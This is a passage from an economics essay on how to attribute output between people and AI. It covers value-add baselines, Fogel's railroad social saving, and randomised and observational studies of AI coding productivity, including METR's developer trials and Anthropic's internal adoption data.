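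This reversal occurs only if people and AI combine their knowledge imperfectly. If a person could always complete the AI's partial solutions, an AI that improved in its weaker area would take over only problems that people were already helping to solve, and the marginal product of labour would fall along with the gap. The model also assumes that AI goes first and that a person needs as much time to deal with a failed problem as to start a new one. Many teams pass work back and forth instead, so the simple formula doesn't cover them.

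The model also shows why prices can't settle the attribution question. They depend on whether machines or people are scarce, even when the work is identical. When computing power is plentiful, some machines work alone, and competition keeps the price of a machine down to what it could earn that way, so people receive the rest of the joint output. If computing power were scarce and some people had to work alone, the owners of the machines would receive the gain instead. By the same reasoning, the AI in the 100/10/180 example would earn 10 units when AI is plentiful and 80 when people are plentiful, the same figures as when the AI came first and last.

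### Can separate tasks be credited separately?

Much office work consists of distinct tasks, and it seems natural to credit each task to whoever did it. If an AI translates 50 letters and a person translates 50 more of the same length and quality, a forecaster can credit each with half the output. The attribution argument fails at its second step in this case because neither translator makes the other more productive.

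Most tasks are less independent than they look, because somebody has to choose the work, specify it and check the result. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model the choosing. A worker improves a product step by step and spots each new opportunity with probability γ (gamma). The process ends when the worker fails to spot one. If each improvement has a net benefit of M, the expected total is

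V = γM / (1 − γ).

Suppose a tool raises M from $1 to $2. The tool adds $1 in total for a worker with γ = 0.5 and $9 for a worker with γ = 0.9. It adds the same value to each improvement in both cases, but the better worker finds many more improvements. A task log would list only the improvements that the tool helped carry out, and would not record the worker's ability to find them.

Specifying a task can matter just as much. An agent may write a whole program from a single paragraph of instructions, but with slightly different instructions it could have written a program nobody needed.

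Gan models the checking of AI work. Suppose an AI writes 100 drafts, software can check 20 of them, and people have time to check 40 of the other 80, for a total of 60 checked drafts. If the AI doubles its output to 200, software can check 40, but people still have time for only 40, so the total rises from 60 to 80. If only checked drafts are usable, doubling the AI's work adds a third to useful output. If software could check everything, doubling the AI's work would double useful output, because people's time would no longer limit it.

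Even the boundaries between tasks can depend on who does the neighbouring ones. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat production as a sequence of steps that all have to succeed. A company may give AI a step that people do better, because handing it to a person would interrupt a chain of steps that AI can otherwise run by itself. They find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps beside it. A forecaster who judged that step in isolation would miss the benefit to the rest of the chain and think the company had made a mistake.

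Crediting AI and people separately is still a fair approximation for some work. It requires that a task's value doesn't depend on how well other tasks are done, that someone would have requested the task anyway, and that checking the result takes little effort. Routine translation and data entry often meet these conditions, but research rarely does, because the choice of what to investigate can determine whether any of the later work matters.

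### Whether the problem fades as AI works alone

If AI could do everything without people, there would be no joint output to divide. The next table shows whether the problem disappears gradually as AI becomes more capable, using a CES function with an elasticity of substitution of 2. People alone always produce 100. AI's share is lowest when it is added first and highest when it is added last.

| Output of AI alone | Output together | AI's lowest share | AI's highest share |
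|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 173 | 6% | 42% |
| 100 | 400 | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1,732 | 58% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 106,425 | 94% | 99.9% |

The uncertainty about AI's share of joint output grows at first, and is greatest when people and AI would produce equal amounts alone. Even when AI alone would produce ten times as much as people alone, its share could be anywhere from 58 to 94 per cent. The range becomes narrow only when AI alone would produce vastly more than people. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or less, the range never narrows, because no amount of AI can produce anything without people.

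The relevant measure is therefore how much of the present output AI could produce without people. An agent that works for ten hours between questions has become more independent, but if the project would fail without people's answers, AI alone may still produce close to nothing. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) similarly distinguishes AI that can pursue projects itself from AI that can only advise people. AI that can only advise produces nothing alone, so better advice does not reduce the attribution problem.

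Even when tasks depend heavily on one another, machines may eventually do all of them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study an economy in which machines learn from data. They show that if tasks are gross complements and machines' productivity in every task grows without limit as data accumulates, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run. The last part of this process is slow because the share of tasks done by people eventually falls as a power law, with each halving taking longer than the one before.

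Cost could stop the process earlier. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that improving an AI system often becomes much more expensive as it approaches perfect accuracy. A company can then save money by letting AI do part of a task and keeping people for the rest, even when full automation is technically possible. They estimated the size of the effect only for computer vision, using systems that companies adapt to particular tasks. When many companies share one system, the cost per user falls and companies automate more, so the effect may be weaker for general-purpose language models that millions of people use.

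Law and responsibility may also keep people in the process. Gan assumes that some evaluation will always remain human, because organisations cannot fully delegate certification and liability. This assumption depends on institutions, which can change. If a person must sign every audit but signs whatever the AI produces, removing the person would reduce the number of legally valid audits to zero without changing the audits' quality. Whether the AI could have done the work alone then depends on whether output means a good audit or a legally valid one.

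## Value-add: output with AI minus output without it

A forecaster who can't divide joint output can still measure how much of it depends on AI. *Value-add* is output with AI minus output without it, Y(H, A) − Y(H, 0). For the company that makes 180 units with AI and 100 without it, value-add is 80. This includes the 10 units AI could make alone and all 70 that exist only because people and AI work together. The forecaster doesn't have to decide who deserves credit for the 70 units, because the company would lose them without AI.

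The value-adds of different inputs overlap, so they are not shares of output. The company makes 180 units and would lose 80 of them without AI and 170 without people. The overlap grows with the number of essential inputs. If the company can produce nothing without electricity or its customer database, each of those has a value-add of 180. The four value-adds then sum to 610, more than three times what the company makes, though each is correct for the loss of that input alone.

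### Three baselines

"Output without AI" can describe several situations. In this invented example, a team makes 180 units with AI:

| Baseline | Output without AI | Value-add | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team loses AI tomorrow | 90 | 90 | 2.00 |
| The team loses AI but has a year to adjust | 110 | 70 | 1.64 |
| Nobody ever built AI | 100 | 80 | 1.80 |

A team that lost AI tomorrow would have half-finished agent projects that none of its staff understood, and the staff would be out of practice at doing the work themselves. After a year, they would have relearned old skills and reorganised their work. They would also still have the software and documents that AI helped them make, so they would probably produce more than a team in a world that never had AI. They could produce less if they had lost important skills for good.

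The right baseline depends on the decision. A manager preparing for an outage needs to know what output would be if AI became unavailable tomorrow, while a company considering whether to cancel its AI subscriptions should allow for how it would adjust. Someone estimating how much AI has contributed to economic growth needs to estimate output in a world without AI, which nobody can observe.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, were asked to work without the models for four days. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take, accepted lower standards in their writing and put off some work until the study was over. Counting the tasks they finished would give a misleading value-add, because postponed work would be counted as lost and the decline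 in quality would be left out.

Losing AI can also leave people worse off than if they had never used it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading experiment in which researchers gave about half of the 168 participants AI help and later withdrew it. This group solved 76 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 89 per cent for people who had worked without AI throughout. But in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants kept some of their gains after losing AI, and the researchers found no evidence of harm. Both experiments tested people soon after they lost access, so they provide little evidence about a workforce that has had a year to adjust.

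The way people use AI may explain part of the difference. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites a study in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help understood the code less well afterwards, on average, but those who thought more actively while using it tended to learn more. Two companies with the same output today could therefore lose very different amounts of output if their AI disappeared.

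### One model or all AI

On 29 September 2026, errors disrupted Claude's apps and programming interface for about an hour, according to its status page (Claude Status, 2026). A team that relied entirely on Claude may have been unable to use any AI for part of that time. If Claude had disappeared permanently, the team could have switched to a rival model within days, and its lasting loss of output would have been only the difference between what it could produce with each model.

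Suppose a team makes 180 units with the best model, 172 with the next best and 100 with no AI. AI as a whole has a value-add of 80, but the best model has a value-add of only 8. If the team gains nothing from having both models, the next best has a value-add of zero, and the two value-adds sum to 8, a tenth of what the team would lose without either model. The sum is too low because the models can replace each other, and it would be too high for inputs that need each other.

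Most users have other AI assistants available. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 98.9 per cent of survey respondents had heard of ChatGPT, 95.8 per cent of Gemini, and between 77 and 79 per cent of Claude, Copilot and Meta AI. When one participant in the South Korean study wanted another opinion, they would normally switch from ChatGPT to Grok before asking a person. Switching is harder for a company that has built its software around one model, so that model's value-add is larger for the company, at least for a while.

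Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 removed one model from a whole country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using daily records of over 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. After the ban, experienced users became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced users briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT's value-add was therefore negative for some users in the short term. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of what a ban would do today.

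### One firm or everyone

A firm can lose more when it alone loses AI than when its competitors lose it too. Suppose ten advertising agencies share $10 million of contracts equally. If one of them loses AI and its clients leave for the others, its revenue might fall from $1 million to $400,000. Adding up this loss for all ten gives $6 million. But if they all lost AI at once, clients would have nowhere better to go, and each agency might keep its $1 million. Society's loss would instead be that advertisements were worse or took more work to make.

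Parents' attitudes to AI in education show the same conflict. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. The average amount rose by more than 60 per cent as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 per cent. Yet 44 per cent of parents preferred a world where no students could use AI. The figure was 57 per cent among those who had read about a trial in which students scored nearly 20 per cent lower in mathematics after losing access to AI. Reading about the trial hardly changed what parents would pay for their own child's subscription.

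A product can even have positive value to each user but negative value to users as a group. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found this for TikTok and Instagram among college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, TikTok users would pay an average of $24 to have the platform switched off across their campus for four weeks. But much of the work people do with AI is less competitive than social life or school grades. For example, a laboratory that uses AI to find a better battery material produces something useful no matter how many other laboratories have AI.

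The total loss can also be larger than the sum of separate losses. If only one firm gives up AI, it can still buy software that its suppliers wrote with AI, but it couldn't if every supplier had lost AI too.

### Fogel's social saving

The closest precedent is the economic historian Robert Fogel's work on American railroads. Fogel pointed out that railroads could have taken over nearly all traffic by being slightly cheaper than canals, without making the country much richer. Many historians had considered railroads indispensable to nineteenth-century economic growth, partly because almost everyone used them.

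He measured their importance by their *social saving*, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, writes this as

Social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁,

where P₀ is the price without the new technology, P₁ is the price with it and Q₁ is the quantity people buy at the new price. If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

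Fogel compared the cost of shipping farm goods from the Midwest to the East and South by rail in 1890 with the cost of shipping them by water. To the water cost he added the costs of lost cargo, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter. For shipments within regions, some farms were far from any water, and wagons would have been extremely expensive. He studied detailed maps and proposed 37 extra canals, 5,000 miles in total, that would have been worth building in a country without railroads. After extending his results to other freight, but not to passengers, he concluded that railroads saved at most 4.7 per cent of gross national product (GNP) in 1890.

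The economic historian Lance Davis describes the book's main conclusion as a three-month delay: the country would have reached its income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. That fits the saving on farm goods sent between regions, about 1 per cent of national income, better than the 4.7 per cent for all freight. If income per person grew by 2 per cent a year, a loss of 4.7 per cent would take more than two years to make up.

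These figures depend heavily on the choice of alternative. If wagons had been the only other form of transport, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Similarly, AI's contribution looks much larger when compared with work done entirely by hand than with work done using ordinary software and last year's models.

Fogel's social saving is the extra cost of producing the same output without AI, whereas value-add is the output lost when AI is removed and the other inputs stay the same. The remote-worker equivalent is closer to social saving. If hiring people is the only alternative to AI, AI's social saving is the wages of N extra workers minus the cost of the AI. For the team of three report writers, those wages were $4,000 a week, but AI added only $3,000 worth of reports.

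Social saving usually exceeds the true benefit because it too assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price. Leunig calculates that if a 1 per cent rise in price reduces demand by about 1 per cent, the true benefit is 69 per cent of the social saving when the price halves, and only 26 per cent when it falls to a tenth. In the earlier example where the price of an hour's work fell from $50 to $1, the social saving on 500 hours is $24,500, but the benefit to customers is $1,956, or 8 per cent of that. This error is likely to be much more serious for AI than for railroads, because AI can reduce the cost of some tasks by far more.

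Critics also objected that Fogel treated prices as if they were costs. If an AI company sells its services below cost to win customers, using its prices would overstate the saving from AI. Another criticism was that canals might have become congested and expensive if they had carried all the railroads' traffic. Replacing AI with people across a whole economy could likewise require more skilled workers than exist, and employers would bid up wages long before they had hired enough.

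Other critics suggest Fogel's figure was too low. The economist Paul David argued that cheap transport let other industries grow and become more efficient, so the full benefit could be ten times as large. He gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the Sears mail-order company, which sold perhaps 40,000 different products by 1897 and needed fast, reliable delivery.

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) measured some of these indirect effects, using census records of manufacturing in each county. Many factories were smaller than was efficient, for example because their owners couldn't borrow enough, so an extra dollar spent on materials or labour produced more than a dollar of output. Railroads gave these factories access to more customers and encouraged them to expand. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5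 per cent lower, in addition to a direct loss of 2.7 per cent based on Fogel's work.

That estimate assumes the same national population with or without railroads. If fewer people would have immigrated to a poorer country, the loss in productivity rises to 27 per cent. Adjustment can therefore increase the loss for a country, even though it reduces the loss for the team in the table. For AI, the equivalent would be companies and research projects that nobody would have started without it. A survey of existing firms can't detect these.

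The size of the loss also depends on how broadly it is measured. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) estimate that removing all railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 60 per cent. According to Hornbeck and Rotemberg, the same study found a loss of only 3.2 per cent for the whole economy. AI could likewise be essential to one industry yet add only a few per cent to national output.

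Heavily used railroad lines did not necessarily add much value. Leunig cites a finding that before the Civil War the main trunk lines provided only 8 per cent of the railroads' social saving, because they mostly followed routes that already had good canals. The most valuable lines replaced wagons. AI may similarly add the most value where people had no good way of doing the work before, even if those tasks use few tokens.

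### Putting a value on output

To calculate value-add, a forecaster must value output with and without AI on the same scale. Counting finished items isn't enough if their quality changes. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a report on a field experiment in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, recommends judging speed, customer ratings and repeat enquiries together. Ratings rose most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings, and fell for those who started with the highest. Measuring only speed would have missed this decline.

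The value of the same product may also depend on whether buyers know that AI made it. *Creative destruction* (2026) reports an experiment in which consumers were willing to pay more for games designed by AI than for games designed by people. The premium was more than a third smaller when they knew which games AI had designed, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

Businesses often use simpler measures. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises companies to count the tasks that meet their quality standard and divide the full cost, including staff time and corrections, by that number. The resulting cost per task is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't measure value-add because it includes no baseline for output without AI. If a support team resolves 1,000 problems a week with AI and the same people would have resolved 700 without it, the value-add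 is 300 problems a week, regardless of how many the AI handled.

When work has no market price, researchers can ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would go without all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate the range of valuations.

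In March 2026 the mean valuation was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Users of different tools gave similar valuations, which suggests the tools can largely replace one another. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total for July at $183 billion. The increase since March came from growth in the number of users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

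The mean is sensitive to the highest valuations. About 12 per cent of respondents refused $500, but the calculation treats them as if they would have accepted it. If they had all wanted $1,000, the mean would rise by about $60, or nearly half, while the median would stay the same.

The lab's method for explaining growth in the total also deals with a joint gain. The total rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. Higher valuations account for about $31 billion of this at the original number of users, and new users account for $19 billion at the original valuation. The other $5 billion or so exists only because users and valuations both rose. The lab reports it separately as an "interaction" and does not divide it between the two.

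The baseline in these surveys is that one person loses all AI for a month, starting tomorrow, while everyone else keeps it. A person can postpone some work for a month but not for a year, so the annual total may be too low. But part of a person's valuation may come from the fear of falling behind others, which would disappear if everyone lost AI. The answers also include the value of entertainment and private conversation, and omit most of what employers gain from their employees' use of AI.

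The payments are hypothetical too. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018) explored this kind of survey for free digital goods and compared it with experiments in which people really had to give up Facebook. A similar test for AI would show whether people who say they would accept $10 to give it up actually do.

### Whether value-add credits AI with human skill

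Suppose an experienced consultant uses an AI draft to produce a report worth $10,000 more than the one they would have written alone. A novice using the same draft produces a report worth only $1,000 more than their unaided one. The AI did the same work both times, but its value-add is ten times as large for the consultant. It seems unfair to credit AI with a gain that depends so much on the consultant's judgement.

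The same is true of any worker who joins a team. A research assistant also adds more when working for the consultant than for the novice, and a new engineer benefits from tools and customers that colleagues spent years acquiring. An employer deciding whether to hire someone wants to know how much the team's output will rise, including the part that depends on everyone else. The remote-worker equivalent measures AI and people the same way, because the N extra workers also benefit from the existing staff's skills.

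Value-add can rise even when AI hasn't improved. If better training doubles a company's output with AI from 180 to 360 and its output without AI from 100 to 200, value-add doubles from 80 to 160. N, the number of extra workers needed to match the AI, stays the same as long as those workers have the same training. But skill doesn't always raise output with and without AI by the same proportion. At Alibaba, the agents with the lowest ratings gained most from AI, so a forecaster who studied only the best agents would have underestimated its value to the rest.

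## Experiments and field studies that compare work with and without AI

To measure uplift or value-add, researchers need to know what the same people would have produced without AI. The most reliable method is a *randomised controlled trial*, in which researchers randomly choose who uses AI or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike in other respects, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

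### METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI tools that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

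The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they chose any tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

It matters that the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14 to 51 per cent in measures such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Those measures can rise when AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or when people split one job into three. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in the time a given task took:

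S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Over 246 tasks, developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (S = +19 per cent), with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from +2 to +39 per cent. A task that took two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The uplift in output per hour was therefore 1/1.19, or 0.84, which means AI reduced these developers' output per hour by about 16 per cent.

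AI increased the time the developers took, although they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24 per cent. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a reduction of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent.

The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Anthropic points to the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, and knowledge that the AI lacked. Someone new to a project would probably have benefited more. The models are also long out of date, so the 19 per cent slowdown is of little use for estimating N today. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is harder to dismiss, because they had just done the work themselves.

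### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift in output per hour |
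|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the original developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The later estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing from the trial.

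Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

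A study can greatly understate the uplift from AI if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, an uplift of about 3. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the other eight take 16 hours by hand and 14.4 hours with AI, and the measured uplift is only about 1.1.

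Unfinished work can cause a similar bias. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the tasks they do finish make work without AI look quicker than it is. Agents also make time harder to record, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. A developer who spends an hour switching between two tasks might record an hour for each, which would make work with AI look half as fast as it was.

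Changing the design can solve some of these problems but make others worse. If each developer did all their tasks with AI or all without it, they would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those assigned to work without AI would have more reason to refuse to take part. Higher pay for a shorter, more intensive trial might persuade them. But the trial becomes more expensive as AI improves, because someone has to pay for the extra hours the work takes without it. The baseline is therefore becoming harder to measure while the difference AI makes is probably growing.

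### Using an older model as the baseline

A trial that compares two AI models doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

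Participants couldn't withhold tasks that favoured AI, and the program's running time provided a clear score. But N requires a comparison with people who have no AI, so researchers would still have to measure the gain from Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast, and if Opus 4.6 doubles their speed, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. These estimates multiply the gain from Opus 4.6 by Fable 5's further gain of 1.8 times. This assumes that people without AI could eventually reach the same performance, which may be false for difficult work.

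The pilot counted only active human time, so it did not include time when an agent worked while its user was at lunch. A speed-up of 1.8 times also does not mean that the final programs were 1.8 times as good. If the most useful improvements are easy to find in the first few hours, both groups could have similar programs after eight hours.

### People who chose to use agents

At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted AI agents with 74 who did not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Their colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's code.

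Equal deletion rates are some evidence that the extra code was sound, but people can only remove faulty code if they notice the faults. Hochstein cites the study's estimate that someone in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents write in a week. The Decoder quotes a report in which Anthropic judged that Claude's code had been "somewhat worse" than code written by people in late 2025.

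Wilmers and colleagues caution that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Suppose adopters go from 100 lines of code a day to 220, while other engineers go from 100 to 130. Subtracting the other engineers' increase of 30 from the adopters' increase of 120 gives an estimated effect of 90 lines a day. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes changes that affect both groups equally. But if the adopters had just started projects that would have added another 40 lines a day anyway, the agents added only 50.

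The study also followed the same employees over time, and their output rose as they adopted new tools. This rules out the explanation that adopters had always been more productive, though they may have adopted the tools when they had more to do. Dividing the company's total output by its headcount is less reliable. Commits (saved changes to code) per engineer have risen 5.1-fold since December 2025, but junior employees' share of the staff also fell from 21 to 14 per cent. More experienced engineers might have made more commits anyway, but they are very unlikely to have made five times as many.

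Studies of social scientists show more clearly how adopters differ from other people. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 researchers, of whom 20 per cent had adopted coding agents by choice. These adopters posted more working papers and grant proposals than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Anthropic then ran a trial with researchers who had not yet adopted agents, and randomly gave 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months the researchers given access had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers.

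Productive researchers probably tend to adopt agents early, so comparing them with everyone else overstates what agents do for an average researcher. But the voluntary adopters had also had more time to practise, and six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, so a longer trial might show a larger effect.

Some people in the control group also used AI. For robustness checks, which test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis, 28 per cent of the control group used it, compared with 39 per cent of the people who received Claude Code. For data cleaning, the figures were 25 and 34 per cent. The 14 per cent average increase in projects includes people who hardly used their free access, so the effect may have been larger for those who changed how they worked.

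### Effects on colleagues and on finished software

Many studies of software work count *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who adopted agents in early 2026 merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted all four months of the study.

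Engineers at Microsoft mostly started using agents after seeing colleagues use them. Such contact between colleagues can bias a comparison of adopters with non-adopters in either direction. In a hypothetical team, half the engineers adopt agents and merge 24 per cent more pull requests. If the other half merge 10 per cent fewer because they have to review the extra code, adopters appear to be 38 per cent ahead, but the team produces only 7 per cent more. If the other half instead learn techniques from the adopters and merge 10 per cent more, the adopters are only 13 per cent ahead, while the team produces 17 per cent more.

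Comparing whole firms avoids much of this problem, because a firm's results include the effects on every colleague. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of the code. A forecaster who converted the coding gain directly into workers would therefore overestimate N for the firm.

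*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI coding, cites a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. The rise in bugs per developer could mean that each developer was submitting more code, but that can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request, which suggests that the average change had become riskier.

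Lines of code are a worse measure than pull requests because AI often writes more of them for the same purpose. Kwa reports that in METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. METR chose at random which tasks allowed AI, so the extra lines were probably not due to larger tasks.

Longer code probably explains only part of the eightfold increase at Anthropic. Code per contributor reached 2.5 times its earlier level by the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Kwa argues that AI was already writing most of the code when the increase was 2.5-fold, so a change in who wrote it can't explain most of the later growth. But some of the new code may be worth little, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

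Kwa also gives a rough lower limit on the value of such code. If AI makes people 25 times as fast at writing it, and they choose to spend an hour on it, that hour should be worth at least as much to them as an hour of their main work. Code that would take an hour to write by hand should then be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of their main work. The argument fails if people write the code because it is fun, which Kwa considers plausible.

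Trials can also underestimate AI's effect when they give people a new tool but leave their jobs unchanged. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. A firm whose reviewers can't keep up might automate some of its checks or move programmers into review, but a trial of a few weeks would end before these changes had any effect. The interviews don't show how large such gains are, and companies that have bought Claude may be more enthusiastic about AI than others.

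The same companies reported few layoffs but less hiring. This also complicates measurement, because a firm may use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people. Suppose 100 people produced 100 units before a firm adopted AI, and 90 people produce 100 units with it. Output hasn't changed, but if 90 people would have produced only 90 units without AI, AI's value-add is 10 units.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

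A trial that compares people with and without AI can measure value-add, but not how much of the gain AI could have produced by itself. Researchers can measure this too if they add a group in which AI works alone, because they then observe Y(H, 0), Y(0, A) and Y(H, A). If joint output exceeds the sum of the other two, the excess exists only because people and AI work together, like the 70 units in the earlier example.

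Success rates need a different test because they can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose people solve 60 per cent of a set of problems and AI solves 50 per cent. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of the problems, so at least one of them solves each of the other 80 per cent. A team of people and AI that solves 85 per cent therefore does better than it could by always picking the right answer from two separate attempts. A team that solves 70 per cent does better than either people or AI alone, but misses some problems that one of them could have solved.

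In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published articles and find errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with only minimal guidance. The experiment took place in 2024, when ChatGPT ran on models of the GPT-4 generation.

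Teams without AI and teams with an AI assistant were about equally successful at reproducing results, while the success rate of AI-led teams was 57 percentage points lower than that of teams without AI. Teams without AI also found 0.7 more major errors per team than those with an assistant and 1.1 more than AI-led teams, so AI assistance had a negative value-add for finding major errors. Researchers still guided the AI in the AI-led teams, so those results are an imperfect measure of what AI can do alone. Without that guidance, it would probably have done even worse.

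Models have improved too much since 2024 for these results to describe current AI. Newer studies cover parts of the same design. METR's pilot shows what people achieve with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, and Epoch AI's autumn 2026 tests, described earlier, show how current models do on real research tasks alone. Combining these results would not show whether people and AI complement each other, because the tasks and scoring differ. Testing that would require the same people to attempt comparable tasks with and without AI, and the AI to attempt them alone.

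### What staff believe about their own uplift

AI companies also ask their staff to estimate uplift. A survey is much cheaper than a trial, and nobody has to stop using AI.

| Who answered | When | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers in METR's first trial | 2025, after the trial | Tasks took 20% less time, or 1.25 times the speed |
| 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | August 2025 | 50% more productive on average |
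| 349 technical workers in METR's survey | February to April 2026 | Median of 1.4 to 2 times the value and 3 times the speed |
| 130 Anthropic employees | March 2026 | Median of 4 times the output |

METR asked about speed and value separately because AI leads people to take on less valuable work that it does quickly. The median answer for speed was therefore higher than the medians for value.

Anthropic's survey from August 2025 also suggests that time savings vary widely. Some employees spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to correct its code, while 14 per cent believed it had more than doubled their productivity. To support the average gain of 50 per cent, Anthropic notes that its engineers merged 67 per cent more pull requests a day when it adopted Claude Code. But pull request counts can also overstate productivity, so the agreement between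 the two figures is weak evidence that either is right.

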